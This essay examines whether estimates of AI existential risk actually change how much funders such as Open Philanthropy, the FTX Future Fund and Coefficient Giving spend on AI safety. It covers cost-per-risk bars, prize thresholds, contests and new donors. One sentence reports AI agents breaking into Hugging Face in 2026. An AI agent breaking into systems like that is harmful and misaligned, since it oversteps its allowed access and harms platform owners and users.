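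Open Philanthropy looked for a long-term equivalent and chose faster responses to new diseases. Money could pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses, equipment to identify a virus on the spot, and quicker drug development. Together these might allow distribution of a vaccine or treatment to begin in a few weeks to a month, instead of several months to a year.

Open Philanthropy assumed that the world would eventually develop this ability anyway, and that philanthropy would bring it forward by perhaps a year, say from 2041 to 2040. This would remove part of one year's existential risk from pandemics. Dividing the cost by the risk removed gave about $200 trillion per world saved. At that rate, reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points would cost $20 billion.

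Cotra meant the figure as a conservative estimate of cost, not a judgement of what the world is worth. Open Philanthropy thought AI safety did more good per dollar, but it was unsure whether so small a field had enough grantees to absorb the money. Partly for that reason, it based the estimate on pandemic work, where laboratories, vaccines and factories are expensive and it could be confident of spending a great deal.

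In November 2021, readers argued about whether the estimate was a useful benchmark. One was comfortable paying about $100 million to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, leaned against paying $1 billion, and was baffled by a price of $20 billion. Another explained that the estimate was only a lower bound on how much good the last dollar would do. The first reader replied that a lower bound is a poor guide to what to fund. A funder can safely reject a project that does less good per dollar than the lower bound, but a project that does slightly more might still do less good per dollar than the last dollar actually would.

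The readers also divided $200 trillion by the world's population of about 8 billion, which gives $25,000 for each living person saved. That is about five times the usual cost of saving a life with malaria nets. By this rough calculation, the pandemic programme beats malaria nets only for a donor who also gives considerable weight to future generations.

The choice of bar greatly affects how much a risk estimate matters. If the risk is 10%, a hypothetical $10 million AI project that removes 1/100,000 of it costs $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points removed. A funder with a bar of $20 billion should support the project unless the estimated risk falls below 0.5%, while a funder with a bar of $1 billion should reject it if the estimate falls below 10%. At a bar of $100 million, the project would only just qualify if catastrophe were certain.

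Because the bar was based on pandemic work, the estimated AI risk also did not cancel out of the comparison. By early 2021, however, Cotra had started a new estimate in which about ten AI projects would each receive a tenth of the money. If the last dollar also goes to AI safety, the estimated risk loses much of its effect on the budget.

### The Future Fund's prize

The FTX Future Fund linked money to probabilities more openly. In September 2022, it offered large sums for published arguments that changed its views, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). These probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and did not necessarily represent the whole team's views.

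| Belief | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AGI and suffer an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

Smaller prizes started at $15,000, and entrants had three months. A separate panel of forecasters with strong track records could recommend further prizes if they thought the fund had overlooked a good argument.

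Beckstead and colleagues thought the fund's interest in AI might be mistaken, too small, or focused on the wrong part of the problem. They wrote that learning which was true "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". This is probably the clearest public statement by an AI safety funder that a better estimate would affect its spending.

The fund mostly wanted to reward large corrections to its estimates, which it said would have clearer consequences for its work and be easier to recognise. An argument that moved the first estimate from 15% to 20% might have won a smaller prize, but the fund did not suggest that such a shift would change its budget. The thresholds therefore roughly show how wrong the fund thought it had to be before its plans would change significantly. For the first estimate, the upper threshold was five times the lower one.

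Funders could also have acted more easily on a lower risk estimate than on a higher one. A fund that decided the risk was below 3% could have cut its AI grants at once, but one that decided it was above 75% would still have had to find people and projects to fund.

One commenter also complained that the prize excluded arguments about tractability, such as the view that AI risk is high but money can do little about it. If that view is right, the fund should spend less, but nobody could win one of the two larger prizes for proving it. Others wanted more time, and some did not know which arguments would change Beckstead's mind. He answered that he mostly agreed with Carlsmith's analysis and would probably change his estimate if someone showed that its individual probabilities should be much higher or lower.

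Another commenter doubted that outsiders could persuade funders at all. The commenter pointed out that two of the three academic economists who reviewed an Open Philanthropy report on explosive economic growth thought such growth much less likely than the report's author did, but Karnofsky came out of the review more confident. The author replied that the reviews were more favourable than the commenter suggested and that he had published answers to them.

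Cotra had given a reason to expect such disagreements to last. In her experience, most large disputes about AI timelines or risk come from different intuitions about how much weight each consideration deserves, and new facts or better models don't easily change those intuitions. Publishing a more careful estimate may therefore not change a funder's budget, because the funder may not believe it.

The Future Fund never chose a winner, because FTX filed for bankruptcy less than two months after the announcement and the fund's staff resigned. Writing in a personal capacity, Beckstead said it was very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes and suggested that entrants save their work for a contest at Open Philanthropy.

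### Open Philanthropy's contest

In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) invited people to keep working on their essays. Open Philanthropy opened the contest in March 2023 and asked entrants when AGI would arrive and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. It offered $225,000 in six prizes, far less than the Future Fund had offered. It also gave credit to essays that clarified a concept or showed what to study next, even if no judge changed an estimate.

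The judges were Open Philanthropy employees from the global health and long-term sides. Before they read the essays, their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. They already disagreed by more than the Future Fund thought its own estimate would have to move for it to change its plans. The lowest estimate was below the 7% at which the Future Fund would have paid $500,000, and the highest was well above 35%.

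Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest received 135 entries. The winning essays mostly argued for lower risk or later AI, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect AGI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, and called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

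When a reader asked whether Open Philanthropy was now less worried, Schukraft said that its staff had no single view and that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". He gave no new probabilities and mentioned no change in spending.

The judges hardly changed their estimates, so the result is only weak evidence that better estimates don't matter. But it suggests that a funder can't easily change its views much by running a contest. The contest cost only about 0.5% of Open Philanthropy's AI grants for 2023, so even a small chance of finding a serious error could have justified it.

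### Whether a 10% risk and a 50% risk lead to the same grants

No major AI safety funder seems to have said publicly that it would spend the same amount whether the risk was 10% or 50%. The closest evidence is that Open Philanthropy staff with estimates across most of that range helped to run the same organisation. In an earlier survey, four of them put the chance that AI would make the future drastically worse at 50%, 50%, 35% and 6%.

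Berger's recent explanation of the early AI grants also does not depend on a precise probability. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) quotes him describing the original case as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That reasoning can justify starting work on AI whether the estimate is 5% or 50%, but it does not determine how much to spend.

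Once a donor has committed money to AI safety, a new estimate may affect the choice of projects more than the size of the budget. A funder that thinks catastrophe is 50% likely may reasonably pay to delay the most powerful AI systems, even if everyone who would have benefited from them loses a lot. At 10%, the same funder may prefer safety tests and other precautions with smaller downsides. The likely cause of a catastrophe also matters. One of the Future Fund's commenters pointed out that the danger might be concentrated in particular situations, such as a war between major powers. A funder that accepted this could move money from technical research to preventing those situations without changing its overall estimate.

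The expected date of transformative AI can affect a budget even more directly. In 2021 Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI safety to appear roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Earlier than that, few people would want to do the work, and later events might undo its effects. After that period, so much other money might have arrived that each donation would matter less. The best period for spending would therefore be 2045–2050 if transformative AI arrived in 2055, but 2022–2027 if it arrived in 2032, even if the probability of catastrophe were 10% in both cases.

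Coefficient Giving has started to plan around dates in this way. In his March 2026 letter, published by Coefficient, Berger wrote that Claire Zabel was building a team to prepare for the possibility that powerful AI arrives soon. For the time being, Coefficient was also spreading its AI grants across work that seemed useful in many futures, which makes any single estimate less important.

Carlsmith and Cotra, who produced Open Philanthropy's best-known estimates of AI risk and timelines, both left in 2025. Berger was sad to lose them, but he wanted researchers who could draw up funding plans, which suggests that in 2026 he thought Coefficient was shorter on ideas about what to fund than on forecasts.

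Coefficient's spending on other causes also grew that year, so AI safety did not simply take money from them. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, Coefficient announced the gift in July, after committing $175 million for 2026. Both organizations also lowered their funding bars. When causes compete for the same money, a lower bar in global health means more AI projects can get funded even if the estimated risk stays the same.

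A higher estimate of the risk could still move money between causes. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in its letter that some of its budget decisions meant giving more to one outlook and less to another. But because budgets were growing, Berger wanted staff to think less about such trade-offs and more about ambitious projects.

### Donors who give nothing to AI safety

Beliefs about the risk probably matter most for donors who have not yet given to AI safety. A shortage of grantmakers cannot explain why someone with $1 million to give has never supported the field, since that person could give it to an existing group or to a fund with its own evaluators. By 2025, Coefficient Giving was seeking such donors.

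Most philanthropic money belongs to people in this position. Berger told Smith that the $40 billion a year he expected from AI wealth would be less than 10% of American philanthropy, which puts the total above $400 billion. Manifund expected AI safety giving in 2026, including Coefficient's, to be about $1.85 billion, less than 0.5% of that total. If other donors moved another 1% of American giving to AI safety, the field would gain at least $4 billion a year. It could not use that much money well at first, but its size would then depend much more on grantees and staff than on donors' beliefs.

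A donor may give nothing because they think the risk is low, but also because they have never considered the subject, care more about a local hospital, or think governments should pay. Berger told Smith that ten years ago people found an interest in AI safety "really weird", and he regards seeming weird as a disadvantage.

Some people also expect very capable AI but not a very different world. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a panel of investors, technologists and safety researchers whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can. About seven of the ten panelists thought AGI would probably arrive by 2030. Eight of the ten then predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra asked about the apparent contradiction, some of them switched to a weaker definition of AGI. Showing people like these an earlier date for AGI would probably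 not make them donate, because they would first have to believe that it could transform society.

Berger was once a sceptic, but events helped persuade him, and by September 2026 he thought the dangers his colleagues had predicted were appearing. In July, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had asked Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, to help analyse what happened. An incident like this can make a danger seem real to donors who would not read a long report about its probability. But Berger already ran a large AI safety funder, so his experience is better evidence of how a committed funder's views can change than of why new funders start giving.

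There is little evidence that the donors who entered in 2025 and 2026 did so because of a new risk estimate. In 2025, Coefficient directed over $200 million for donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice the previous year's amount. But that total covered all causes, and Coefficient had expanded its team for working with donors from two people to ten. Better fundraising could explain much of the increase.

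The largest group of possible new donors comes from the AI companies. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI share listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Smith cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, mostly from the two listings.

Many of these people were worried about AI before they were rich. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours AI safety and global health among other causes. Lack of money was the main limit on their giving until the listing gave them shares they can sell. If they now give to AI safety, their gifts will be evidence of what people who already believe in the danger do when they become rich, but poor evidence of what would persuade other wealthy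 people.

The new donors' beliefs will still affect how they divide their giving among causes. Berger told Smith that Coefficient had basically no idea how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals.

### Belief and the supply of grantees

Researchers and founders also act on their beliefs about AI. Cotra thought shorter timelines might leave many career choices unchanged, but that many other people, especially those early in their careers, would and should change their plans substantially. Her interviewer at 80,000 Hours later made a similar point about AI's effect on economic growth, which informed people's estimates put at levels that differ by a factor of a thousand or more. He thought almost anyone who switched from one extreme to the other would probably change what they worked on.

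A risk estimate can raise spending even if no funder changes its budget. Suppose a funder wants to spend $150 million but can find only $100 million worth of good projects. A risk estimate in a widely read report then persuades 100 experienced engineers to apply for safety grants of $300,000 a year each. If the funder has time to evaluate them and finds them suitable, it can spend another $30 million without changing its own estimate of the risk.

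The same report might also lead people to take jobs with employers that need no grants. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that some of the people the organization tries to hire think safety work at a large AI company would do about as much good as grantmaking, and the companies pay far more. If most of the newly worried engineers agree, more people will work on AI safety, but funders will still be short of grantees.
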